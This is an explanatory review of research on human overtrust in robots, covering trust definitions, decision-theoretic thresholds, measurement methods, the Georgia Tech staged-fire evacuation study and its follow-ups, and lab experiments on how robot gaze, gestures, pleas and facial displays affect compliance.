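# Expressive robot faces and bodies and human overtrust

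## What is overtrust in a robot, and how is it measured?

Overtrust in a robot means relying on it when its actual reliability does not justify doing so. Actual reliability is the share of attempts at a given task, in given conditions, that the robot completes correctly and safely. Overtrust is studied in human-robot interaction, a field that draws on engineering and psychology, and the research grew out of older work on autopilots and factory control systems. It has become more pressing as robots move out of factories. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) report that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes, and they name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies developing robots for homes and workplaces.

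Many newer robots have a face, a voice or a humanlike body, and some researchers worry that these features lead people to rely on a robot more than they should. This is plausible, but people also overtrust machines without faces. Pilots have overtrusted autopilots, and in a staged building fire people followed a faceless guide robot, even though some of them had just seen it make mistakes.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

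Much of the research on robots starts from a definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, whether human or machine, expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task or decision to the machine. Beliefs about the machine shape the person's trust, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because of a heavy workload.

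Compliance means doing what a robot asks or advises, whatever the person believes about it. It differs from reliance, which means leaving a task to the robot. Someone who steps aside when a delivery robot asks them to is complying, but they haven't left any task to it. Letting a robot vacuum the house while you are out is reliance, with no request or advice to follow. The two overlap when a person follows a robot's directions instead of working out the route.

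Calibration is the match between how reliable a person believes a robot to be and how reliable it is. Lee and See graph it with the machine's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. The two match along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and the area below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

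They add two refinements that matter for robots with many functions. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has low functional specificity if a person trusts or distrusts the whole machine instead of judging, say, its navigation and its grip separately.

On this account, overtrust is a faulty attitude that may lead to misuse. Robot researchers mostly observe behaviour, so their use of the word has shifted to describe behaviour instead. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, apply it to anyone who uses a machine for more than it can do, whether or not that person would say they trust it. The behavioural sense is more useful for questions of safety, because an attitude does no harm unless someone acts on it.

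### When relying is a mistake

Judging reliance to be unjustified requires a standard. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman (1982) treated placing trust as a bet. One of his cases is a London merchant banker who arranged £200,000 for a Norwegian shipowner within minutes, on the basis of a phone call. The banker knew what he could lose and roughly what he could gain, but he had to estimate the chance that the shipowner would repay.

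The same arithmetic applies to a robot. Let B be the gain if it succeeds, L the loss if it fails and p the probability that it succeeds, and count not using the robot as zero. Relying on it then yields, on average, p × B − (1 − p) × L. That is positive only if

p > L / (B + L).

Coleman wrote the condition as odds, but it is the same rule, and it holds for someone who neither avoids risk nor seeks it.

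Suppose a success gains B = 3 and a failure loses L = 17. The threshold is then 17/20, or 0.85. A person who believes that p = 0.88 expects to gain 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 17 = 0.6 per use, and so relies on the robot. If the robot succeeds only 77.5 per cent of the time, the average result is 0.775 × 3 − 0.225 × 17 = −1.5. The person overestimated p by about ten percentage points, which turned a small expected gain into a larger average loss.

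Many errors in belief do not cause this harm. If the robot's true success rate is 0.88 and the person believes it is 0.95, they are poorly calibrated but still right to use it, though they gain 0.6 per use instead of the 2.0 they expected. If the true rate is 0.90 and the person believes it is 0.80, they leave the robot switched off and forgo a gain of 1.0 each time. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss from a failure were 3 instead of 17, the threshold would drop to 0.5, and the robot with a 77.5 per cent success rate would be worth using. A person whose p is accurate can therefore still make the wrong choice by misjudging the loss. Someone who thinks the loss is 7 when it is 17 uses a threshold of 0.70, which is too low. Ullrich and colleagues cite a definition of overtrust that includes this case, in which a person underestimates the loss, the chance of a mistake,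 or both.

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, makes two objections to this rule. The first is that it offers no alternative to trusting except walking away, when in practice people can monitor, insure or impose penalties. The second is that it takes the probability as given, without explaining where the estimate comes from. To apply the first objection to robots, suppose that standing by with a hand near the stop button lowers the payoff of each use by 0.5 and cuts the loss from 17 to 3. The average payoff from the 77.5 per cent robot is then 1.15, so it is worth using only under supervision. The second objection is more serious here, because most people who meet a robot have no record of its performance and must form their estimate from whatever they can see and hear.

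### Why compliance does not prove overtrust

Following a robot may not be a mistake even if the robot turns out to be wrong. A robot with a success rate of 0.95 is well above the 0.85 threshold, so relying on it is sensible, but it will still fail one time in twenty. An experimenter who looked only at one of those failures would record overtrust, although the person had made a sensible decision and been unlucky.

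In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of studies of AI advice in general. Those studies usually define appropriate reliance as accepting a recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. This definition does not distinguish a wrong belief about the AI's accuracy from a poor decision given that belief. The two errors need different remedies, because publishing the AI's accuracy may correct the belief but will not help someone who knows the figure and makes no effort to use it.

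Guo and colleagues count only the cases in which the advice differs from the answer the person would have given alone, because when the two agree, it is unclear whether the person followed the advice. The reliance level is the probability that the person goes with the advice in those cases. A person over-relies if that level is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information. Guo and colleagues then divide the lost payoff into the part caused by following advice too often or too seldom and the part caused by following it on the wrong occasions. For example, a person might accept half of a robot's suggestions, which could be the right proportion, but still lose payoff by accepting the worse ones.

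The method requires the experimenter to know the person's own answer beforehand. This is easy to collect when the advice appears on a screen after a first guess, but harder when a robot sets off down a corridor and the participant may not have thought about the route.

### What people see in a robot

An expressive cue is a facial expression, gaze, nod, gesture, posture or tone of voice that people read as showing an attitude or inner state. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) also counts coloured lights, wording, and the speed and distance at which a robot approaches as expressive cues. A robot's displayed attitude is the care, confidence or regret that such cues suggest, whether or not anything in the machine corresponds to it. Human likeness is how closely the robot's form resembles a person's, apart from how it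 behaves. Physical presence is whether the robot is in the room or on a screen.

Experiments often vary a robot's expressiveness, human likeness and physical presence together, although they can easily be varied separately. Naderi and colleagues gave a four-legged robot a happy display and a sad one, each with a short message, so the robot was expressive but didn't look like a person. A silent humanoid with a blank visor has a human form but few expressive cues. If participants prefer a smiling, talking humanoid in the laboratory to a plain machine in a video, we can't tell which of these differences caused the preference. The evidence on physical presence has a similar problem. Ullrich and colleagues note that people did not follow a faulty guide robot in virtual studies but did follow one in a real building. The real building also had smoke and a fire alarm, and they suggest that the sense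 of danger may explain the change.

People judge strangers on what social psychologists call warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they are capable). Questionnaires about robots make the same distinction under various names. *Intent-Handover* (2025), a study of robots that pass objects to people, scores perceived competence (the ability to grasp and deliver properly) separately from perceived benevolence (the intent to act in the user's interest). For machines that have no intentions, Lee and See replace competence with performance (what the automation does) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it).

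The two judgements can vary independently. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants rated a human or a robot adviser who recommended either acting or not acting. They placed clearly more moral trust in the human, with an average rating of 4.5 against 3.7 for the robot. Trust in the adviser's capacity did not differ overall, though participants rated robots higher among advisers who recommended action and humans higher among those who recommended inaction. Only competence at the task bears directly on p, and a robot that seems kind may be no better at a task such as carrying a tray.

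### Measures of trust, and what each misses

Researchers infer trust rather than observe it directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review, sorts the methods for doing so into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures.

Questionnaires are the most common measure because they are cheap and easy to repeat, but their quality varies. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) reports that 26.5 per cent of the studies it reviewed used questions the researchers had written for that study, while 20.6 per cent used validated scales. Even validated scales measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two such scales. One includes a question about what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and the other includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". An expressive face could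 plausibly change answers to the second item without changing answers to the first. Both scales also depend on what participants remember afterwards.

A trust score can show overtrust only when compared with a measure of the robot's reliability. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should aim for moderate to high trust, not the maximum. They treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust, though they accept that scores need to be interpreted in context. The answer is a reasonable warning sign, but complete trust may be justified if a robot almost never fails, and even moderate trust may be too much if the robot is unreliable.

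Khan (2026) raises a different problem in *What Are We Measuring?*, that attachment to a robot is not the same as trust in it. Care-home residents talk to PARO, a companion robot, and show distress when staff take it away, but PARO performs no task whose reliability a trust scale could assess. Khan worries that users may stay attached to a robot after its performance has declined and keep accepting its reminders without question. The argument is conceptual so far, and Khan knows of no long-term study that has recorded signs of attachment and also used a validated trust scale.

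Behavioural measures come closer to what matters for safety. The simplest is whether people choose to follow the robot or delegate to it. Naderi and colleagues asked participants whether they would give the robot the task again, alongside a 14-item questionnaire. Ullrich and colleagues had 110 people imagine four weeks on safari while a robot at home fed the cat. Each day they chose between a day trip, out of reach of a telephone, and a dull drive to check that the cat had eaten. Participants checked less often as the successful feedings accumulated, and in the fourth week the robot failed three days in a row. The researchers call use of the robot a proxy for overtrust, since habit can produce the same behaviour. Participants who stopped checking after three good weeks also had some evidence that the robot was reliable, so whether they overtrusted it depends on how bad the cat's death would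 be compared with missing a day trip.

Changed decisions are stronger evidence, because the person has already committed to an answer. Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* describes an experiment at the University of California, Merced, on simulated life-or-death decisions. About two-thirds of participants changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, although the researchers had told them that its advice could be wrong. The design meets the requirement that the advice differ from the person's own judgement, and because the advice was random, the robot's reliability was fixed at chance. Showing overtrust also requires knowing how accurate the participants' first answers were, since a person who is guessing does no worse on average by switching to another guess.

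Such behavioural tests are rare. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews research on whether people have less trust in almost-human figures that unsettle them. It found 46 studies that used only self-report and seven that measured behaviour. In five of those seven, participants responded to a hypothetical scenario or a static representation and did not interact with an agent. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed attempts to improve trust calibration and concluded that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can say about whether an intervention worked.

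Physiological signals include heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and the brain's electrical activity. Researchers can record them continuously without interrupting the task, and they do not depend on what the person is willing to admit. But Naderi and colleagues note that the relation between bodily states and trust is complicated. A person's heart may race beside a robot because of distrust, excitement or something unrelated to the robot, such as a fire alarm.

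Many experiments in this field are Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. This lets researchers test behaviour that no robot can yet produce dependably and decide exactly when the robot will fail. The results show how people respond to a robot that appears to have a certain ability. Researchers need a separate test to find out how well a real robot would do the job, because the operator and the script determine the success rate in a Wizard-of-Oz study.

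## Why did people follow a faulty robot in a staged fire?

The best-known Wizard-of-Oz study of overtrust used a staged fire at Georgia Tech. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people who had just watched a robot guide them badly would still follow it when the building seemed to be on fire. Everyone in the main experiment followed it, although the researchers had expected people to refuse.

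### The experiment

The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them about the fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the volunteers expected to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and answer questions about it. They also knew the study was testing how well the robot could guide people to a room.

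Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the robot as brightly coloured, with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. A hidden researcher controlled it. The main experiment had 26 participants, each paid $10. According to Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 13 had a robot that went efficiently to the conference room, and 13 had one that took a roundabout route. The faulty robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

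While participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and white arms that it used as pointers. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs.

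All 26 participants went where the robot pointed, including the 13 who had seen it make a mistake a few minutes earlier. Some press coverage overstated how many had seen the mistake. Computerworld, for example, reported that all 26 had watched the robot enter the wrong room. The result is still surprising, because people evacuating a building tend to leave by the door they came in through.

The other 16 volunteers took part in small exploratory conditions. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Five people who saw a breakdown followed the robot in the fire anyway, according to Computerworld. Five people took part in a condition Wagner calls "immobilized robot". For the last six, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Four of them did not take the safe way out. Two obeyed the robot, squeezing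 past the furniture according to Gizmodo, and two stayed beside it.

This robot had lights, pointing arms and a sign, but no expressive face. Its arms showed a direction rather than an attitude, although people may read some confidence into pointing. The experiment shows that people will follow a robot with a poor record even when it has no facial expression. It cannot show whether a face would have made things worse, because everyone already followed the robot without one. That question was still open six years later, when Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, listed the effect of a robot's human likeness on evacuees among the matters that "remain speculative".

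### Was it a mistake to follow?

Participants had some reason to follow the robot to the back exit. As Gizmodo points out, they may have thought it was programmed to send them to the best exit, for instance because the fire was close to the entrance. There was smoke in the hallway, and a robot that belongs to the building might well be linked to its alarm system. The robot's detour on the way to a meeting room was only weak evidence about whether it knew where the exits were. The back exit was also a real exit, so nobody was harmed by going there.

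The main experiment shows that a recent error did not reduce compliance, which is not quite the same as showing overtrust. The dark-room test is better evidence, because participants could see that the robot was pointing to a place with no visible exit, but it involved only six people. If four out of six failed to leave safely, the true share in a larger population could be anywhere from about 22 to 96 per cent.

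The study also had no comparison group that met the smoke without a robot, so we cannot tell what people would have done without its advice. Evacuees usually leave the way they came in, so most would probably have gone back to the entrance, but smoke in the hallway might have sent some of them the other way.

### Simulated fires, where mistakes mattered

The same research group has run many evacuations on computer screens, where people were much less forgiving. In the earliest, *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard (2012) asked 15 male students to escape from a burning virtual shopping mall seven times, six times with a robot. Five of the students followed the robot every time, and all of them followed it at least twice. Six said they followed it only until they understood the layout, then took whatever route looked fastest. Four said they lost trust in the robot when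 it passed a clearly marked exit to reach one further away, whereas everyone followed the Georgia Tech robot when it did something similar four years later.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, directly tested how a robot's failure affects people's trust in it. Online participants had to find the exit from a maze-like office twice, and each time they first chose whether to have a robot guide them. An efficient robot reached the exit within about 30 seconds. One faulty robot wandered for about 90 seconds before it found the exit, and another drove to a corner with no exit and stopped.

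In the emergency version, 129 people had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". About 70 per cent chose the robot in the first round, when they knew almost nothing about it. Half of those who then had a faulty robot declined it in the second round, compared with 3 per cent of those who had an efficient one. It made little difference whether the faulty robot had wandered or stopped in a corner.

The other version replaced the emergency with a $1 bonus that shrank after 30 seconds. The share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 per cent after a failure, just as in the emergency version. But use of the robot fell by only 30 per cent, against 17 per cent after an efficient robot, and the difference between the two groups' use in the second round could have been due to chance. Some people kept using a robot that they said they did not trust. In their comments, they mentioned curiosity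 and a belief that the robot was still better than searching alone. This suggests that compliance can be a poor measure of trust, at least when only a dollar is at stake.

The emergency version also lets us ask whether giving up on the robot was sensible. The instructions said that about half of people survived without a robot, so the robot was worth using only if its chance of success was above 0.5. A simple way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every success rate is equally likely at the start. After s successes in n attempts, the estimate is

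(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After one failure in one attempt, the estimated chance that the robot will succeed next time is 1/3, so a person with no earlier opinion should have declined to use it again. Someone who arrived with as much faith in robots as if they had already seen three successes would estimate (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 0.67, and would use it again. The robot always performed the same way in both rounds, so everyone who gave a faulty robot another chance was relying on one that was certain to fail again. They had no way to know this, but the two-round experiment did set the robot's reliability, which the staged fire did not.

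In a larger study, *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2019) had 480 people online follow a robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot took a longer route, driving a figure of eight around an office. An emergency message then appeared with a 40-second countdown. Either a single robot escorted participants towards an exit, or robots at the corridor junctions directed them from one robot to the next. Some participants also saw a crowd of human figures running in the opposite direction. The two exits were equally far away and both out of sight. The table gives the share of participants who followed the robots' guidance, with about 60 people in each cell.

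| Guidance in the simulated emergency | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One escorting robot, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| One escorting robot, crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots at junctions, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots at junctions, crowd running the other way | 2% | 3% |

The drop from 75 to 60 per cent may be due to chance, which would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time with groups of this size. The drop from 45 to 12 per cent is far too large to be chance. A robot that makes a mistake therefore seems to lose most of its influence when people have someone else to follow, and much less when they would otherwise have to guess. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that by explaining its directions, a robot could persuade some people who would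 have gone with the crowd to follow it instead.

Nobody at Georgia Tech had a crowd to follow, so the fair comparison with the staged fire is the 60 per cent. All 13 people in the building followed the faulty robot. That higher rate is unexpected, because they knew of a familiar exit, which should have made them less dependent on the robot than people who could see no exit at all.

### Later evacuations in buildings and in virtual reality

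A larger physical study suggests that much of this difference has nothing to do with forgiving mistakes. For *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during what 112 participants thought was an ordinary robot experiment. Robots offered to lead the participants, who were alone or in groups, to a distant and less familiar exit, and 95.28 per cent followed.

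*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition in more detail. Fourteen people aged 20 to 65 each received $50. A remotely operated robot with four wheels and two arms led each person to a cubicle, where they sat down to read a paper. Four minutes later an experimenter triggered the alarm, and the robot turned and gestured towards the door. Both exits had signs, and the experimenters gave no reason to prefer either. Twelve of the fourteen people followed the robot.

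The procedure included no staged mistakes, so the 95 per cent measures compliance. It is weak evidence of overtrust and useful mainly as a baseline. That figure covers the whole experiment, including a version with several robots. In the online simulation, only 27 per cent of people followed robots standing at junctions, even when the robots had made no mistake and there was no crowd. People in a real building seem far more willing to follow a robot, whatever it has done before. The 13 people who followed a faulty robot at Georgia Tech may have been doing what nearly everyone does in that situation, more than forgiving the robot.

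People do not always respond to physical robots this way. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, knew of only one other team that had tried a physical robot on human evacuees, and its robot got only about 12 per cent of them to follow. That team was interested in crowds, so the figure may be low for the same reason as in the crowd simulations.

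*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier physical evacuation in a virtual reality copy of the building. Participants followed a robot, read an article and heard a fire alarm, after which the robot tried to lead them past nearby exits to a distant one. In this preregistered study, exit choice, evacuation time and trust in the robot were all close to the results from the real building. The danger is no more real in a headset than on a laptop, so the unreality of the fire cannot be the whole reason why people on laptops follow the robot less. Something that the building and the headset share, but the abstracted task people complete at home lacks, must also matter. It could be the feeling of standing next to the robot or the presence of an experimenter.

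Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues designed another virtual reality experiment in which the robot again makes mistakes. It makes two obvious navigation errors while leading a tour of virtual university buildings. Then a fire breaks out or a gunman enters, and the robot leads the participant away from clearly marked exits. The design allows a comparison between RoboThespian, a highly humanlike robot, and a plain wheeled base with arms. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, report that participants take the simulated shooting seriously. They also write that people have a stronger tendency to follow a robot into danger when it looks human, but they give no figures for this. They cite the Georgia Tech fire as evidence of the tendency itself, but that study had no humanoid to compare with the plain robot.

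### Testing the explanations

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that people may have seen the robot as an authority figure. If so, making a robot look more official should make people follow it more. The 2012 mall simulation provides limited evidence on this. It included a robot with fire-engine red stripes and a fire department logo, which the designers added to encourage trust, and a plain white cylinder with exit lettering. Students rated the two almost equally as guides, with averages between 5.1 and 5.6 out of 7. The emergency robot in the 2017 mazes also had signs and waving arms, but it still lost half its users after one failure, so official markings are not enough to make people overlook a mistake. Authority might still have an effect in person, where a lit-up machine in a smoky hallway is harder to ignore than a figure on a screen, but no experiment has compared an official-looking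 robot with a plain one in a staged fire.

Time pressure is a related explanation, since people in a hurry have little chance to consider the robot's earlier behaviour. In the 2017 mazes, people chose whether to use the robot before the clock started, so they had time to think about its failure, which could explain why so many stopped using it. In the 2019 simulation, however, people chose during a 40-second countdown, and among those who saw a crowd, a mistake by the robot still cut the share who followed it from 45 to 12 per cent. A countdown alone therefore does not stop people from taking a robot's record into account.

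Confusion may explain why people followed the robot better than fear does. Wagner and colleagues argue that a fight-or-flight response changes how people decide, but only sets in when they believe they may be in danger. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) likewise warns that simulations may not produce the visceral response of a real emergency. The participants at Georgia Tech gave the staged fire low scores for realism, so terror is an unlikely reason for their behavior. Their scores for confusion, however, did change noticeably. Few of them noticed the exit sign, and they concentrated on the robot. Confused people who look to the most conspicuous thing in the hallway would do the same, even if they were not especially frightened or obedient.

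The label on the robot's side, "Emergency Guide Robot", may have mattered more than its looks. Robinette told Computerworld that people seem to trust a robot with any task it is supposed to be able to do, and the researchers were concerned that participants still believed in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail at a related task. This fits with functional specificity in Lee and See's account of trust. A person could reasonably think that the robot is bad at finding meeting rooms but good at emergencies, because it was built for them. All 26 participants saw the same label, so the experiment cannot show what it contributed. Repeating the experiment without the label would be a cheap way to find out.

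A related explanation is that people credit robots with knowledge the robots do not have. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard raise this possibility in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (2018), and Wagner said after the fire experiment that people also seem to think such systems never make mistakes. It is hard to believe that the 13 people who had just been round in circles with the robot thought it never made mistakes. But it is plausible that participants thought the robot knew more than it did, which would make following it to the back exit a reasonable choice based on a false belief. This explains the dark room less well, because participants there could check the robot's directions against what they could see. The students in the virtual mall who lost trust when the robot passed a marked exit evidently did not assume that it knew something they did not.

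The participants may have trusted the experimenters rather than the robot. They had agreed to follow a robot for a university study and may have assumed that the university would keep them safe. The researchers raised this possibility themselves, and also suggested that participants may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. Trust in the experimenters would explain the low realism scores, the two people who waited beside the robot at the dark room, and the people who followed a robot that an experimenter had called broken, though they may also have supposed that someone had repaired it. It would also help explain the virtual reality result if an experimenter was nearby while the participants wore their headsets. I know of nothing in the 2016 results that rules it out.

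Holbrook and colleagues designed their virtual reality test to address the objection that participants follow the robot because they think the study requires it. Before any crisis begins, the robot tells participants that they can go anywhere and leave it behind, then gives them two minutes to explore. It later explains that they can use any visible exit, and has them choose an exit from the first building and lead the way out. In one condition, the robot announces the emergency and powers down, which shows what people do without its advice. If participants still follow the robot past exits through which they have seen others escape, they are unlikely to think that the study requires it. The same precautions in a staged fire would separate trust in the robot from cooperation with the experimenters, which the 2016 design could not do.

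Although the sample was a small group of students, bad luck in sampling does not explain why people followed the faulty robot more often in the building than in the simulation. If the true rate in the building were 60 per cent, as in the simulation without a crowd, the chance that all 13 people would follow would be 0.6 to the power of 13, or about 1 in 770. But if the true rate were 79 per cent, all 13 would still follow about one time in twenty, so a mistake could put off a fifth of people without the experiment detecting it. Participants in the 14-person condition of 2023 were as old as 65 and mostly followed too, which suggests that the students' age was not the only reason they followed. But the robot in that condition made no mistakes, and nobody has yet repeated the faulty-robot fire with a large and varied group.

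### Should an evacuation robot be authoritative?

Before the staged fire, the group worried mainly that people would not trust a robot enough. In *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2013) looked for designs that would win an evacuee's trust straight away. The 2016 result led Wagner to think it might be more important to ask how to keep people from trusting rescue robots too much.

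Even so, Wagner argued in 2021 that a robot may need an authoritative manner in an emergency, because people are often confused at first and slow to leave. After the World Trade Center bombing in 1993, some were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. In some situations, a robot might demand that people follow it instead of asking whether they need help. A commanding robot could also save lives by drawing some people elsewhere when a crowd heading for the same exit could cause a deadly crush.

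Wagner's own examples also show the danger of trusting a voice with authority. In 2001, announcements over the public address system at the World Trade Center wrongly told people to return to their desks.

Suppose that a commanding manner raises the number of people who follow a robot from 45 in every hundred to 75. Going with the crowd counts as zero, and following the robot has the same payoffs as before, a gain of 3 if it is right or a loss of 17 if it is wrong. On average, the 30 extra followers gain a total of 30 if the robot is right 90 per cent of the time, but lose 45 if it is right only 77.5 per cent of the time. A commanding manner therefore increases the total gain or loss, depending on how reliable the robot is. It brings the least benefit when people are alone with the robot, since nearly all of them follow it already.

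## Do faces, gestures and humanlike bodies make people comply more?

Calmer laboratory experiments can test whether a face or a gesture makes people comply more, which the Georgia Tech fire study could not. In most of them, the robot makes no obvious mistake and asks for something small, such as a change to a list, a few dollars or ten more minutes of dull work. The researchers vary how the robot moves or looks and count how many people do as it asks.

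Expressive movement often raises compliance in these experiments, although some effects are small and some displays lower it. A humanlike body seems to matter less. In one pair of experiments, people kept at a boring task about as long for a converted vacuum cleaner as for a small humanoid robot.

### Gaze, gesture and posture

*Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012) was an early test. People ranked objects by how useful each would be to someone stranded, while a robot made suggestions. They followed more of the suggestions when the robot used nonverbal cues. Bodily cues, meaning where the robot stood, where it looked and how it gestured, persuaded them more than vocal cues alone. The study measured actions, namely whether people moved objects in their rankings. But the robot used the bodily cues together, so we can't tell whether the gaze, the gestures or the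 distance made the difference.

Movement can also make people trust a robot less. Psychologists and roboticists at Northeastern University, MIT and Cornell showed this in 2012 with Nexi, a four-foot humanoid with movable eyebrows, eyelids and jaw. They first had 86 students talk in pairs for five minutes, either face to face or by text chat, and then play one round of a game for money. Each player had four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 each to the partner if given away. Students who had talked face to face predicted what their partner would give about 37 per cent more accurately than those who had used text chat. From the video recordings, the researchers found that touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away were together associated with giving less, though none of the four movements was predictive by itself.

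The researchers had started with twelve kinds of movement, so the four they chose might have fitted those students by chance. To check, they used a robot, Nexi, because people can't reliably control exactly which movements they make. Sixty-four new participants each talked to Nexi for ten minutes. With 31 of them, Nexi made each of the four movements one to three times. With the other 33, it made different conversational gestures but moved about the same amount in total. A hidden woman supplied Nexi's voice without knowing which gestures a second operator was triggering.

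Participants who saw the four movements rated Nexi about three-quarters of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Those who rated it less trustworthy expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. However, the effect on giving was small. In the researchers' statistical model, multiplying the effect of the movements on distrust by the effect of distrust on giving yields a reduction of less than a fifth of a token out of four. Giving a token away also costs the giver $1 whatever the partner does, so a gift reflects generosity as well as trust. People's guesses about what Nexi would give them are a cleaner measure of trust.

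Among the students, the four movements were associated with less generous play. Nexi's movements had no connection with how it would play, because the experimenters had added them. People still judged Nexi by a rule that works slightly better than chance on other people.

In *Improving Request Compliance Through Robot Affect*, Moshkina (2012) set up a mock search-and-rescue scene in which a humanoid robot asked participants to leave. Participants complied better, and responded earlier and faster, when the robot's nonverbal behaviour showed nervousness and fear. This result is also about actions, and the experiment is the closest in this section to the staged fire. Leaving promptly was a sensible response to the scene, so the display probably improved people's decisions in this case. But a robot scripted to look frightened would presumably make people leave a safe room just as quickly.

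Whether a robot's manner suits the occasion may matter more than how expressive it is. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) describes an experiment by Goetz and colleagues in which people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. In other experiments, playful and factual tones were equally effective. In another study, people complied more with emotional language than with logical language, which is slightly worrying because people can check a logical argument.

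A robot's plea can also stop people from doing something. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes an experiment in which 89 students worked through questions and small tasks with Nao, a small humanoid. Afterwards the researchers told them they could switch it off if they liked. In 43 cases the robot protested, said it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to. According to The Next Web (2018), 13 of those 43 people (30 per cent) left it on. The robot stayed silent with the other participants, so it is unclear whether the 13 responded to the displayed fear or to the request itself. A robot that made the same request in a flat voice, without mentioning fear, would have separated the two.

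*A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) summarises a cleaner comparison, from a charity experiment by Wills and colleagues (2016). People were more willing to donate when the robot asking used appropriate gaze and facial expressions than when it did not respond to its surroundings. Both robots asked for money, so the request can't explain the difference. Responsiveness might explain it, because a robot that looks at the right person at the right time also shows that its sensors are working.

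### A sad robot and a bead necklace

Children tend to follow robots' suggestions more readily than adults do. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with 22 children aged 6 to 11 from a school in Paris. Each child made a necklace with QTRobot, a 63-centimetre humanoid with a face on a screen. The child chose a bead and showed it to the robot. A hidden experimenter then made the robot look happy or sad, using its face, its body or both, but no words. The child could then thread the bead or swap it for another. Each child did this twelve times.

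The children swapped the bead on 124 of the 132 occasions when the robot looked sad, and on only 15 of the 132 when it looked happy. This very large difference is in what the children did, not what they said about the robot. However, it is weaker evidence for the effect of emotion than its size suggests, because the display was the only feedback the children got. A red light, or the word "no" in a flat voice, might have worked equally well. The study had no neutral condition, and Zibetti and colleagues recommend adding one in which the robot says that it is happy or sad in a neutral tone. They also accept that the children may have acted out of empathy, obedience or a wish to please a likeable partner.

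Children went along with QTRobot 92 per cent of the time when it used only its face, 92 per cent when it used only its body and 90 per cent when it used both. Zibetti and colleagues had expected the combination to have more influence than either alone, and they suggest that the robot's body isn't expressive enough to add much. A simpler explanation is that the game was too easy to show a difference, because children who already comply nine times out of ten can't comply much more.

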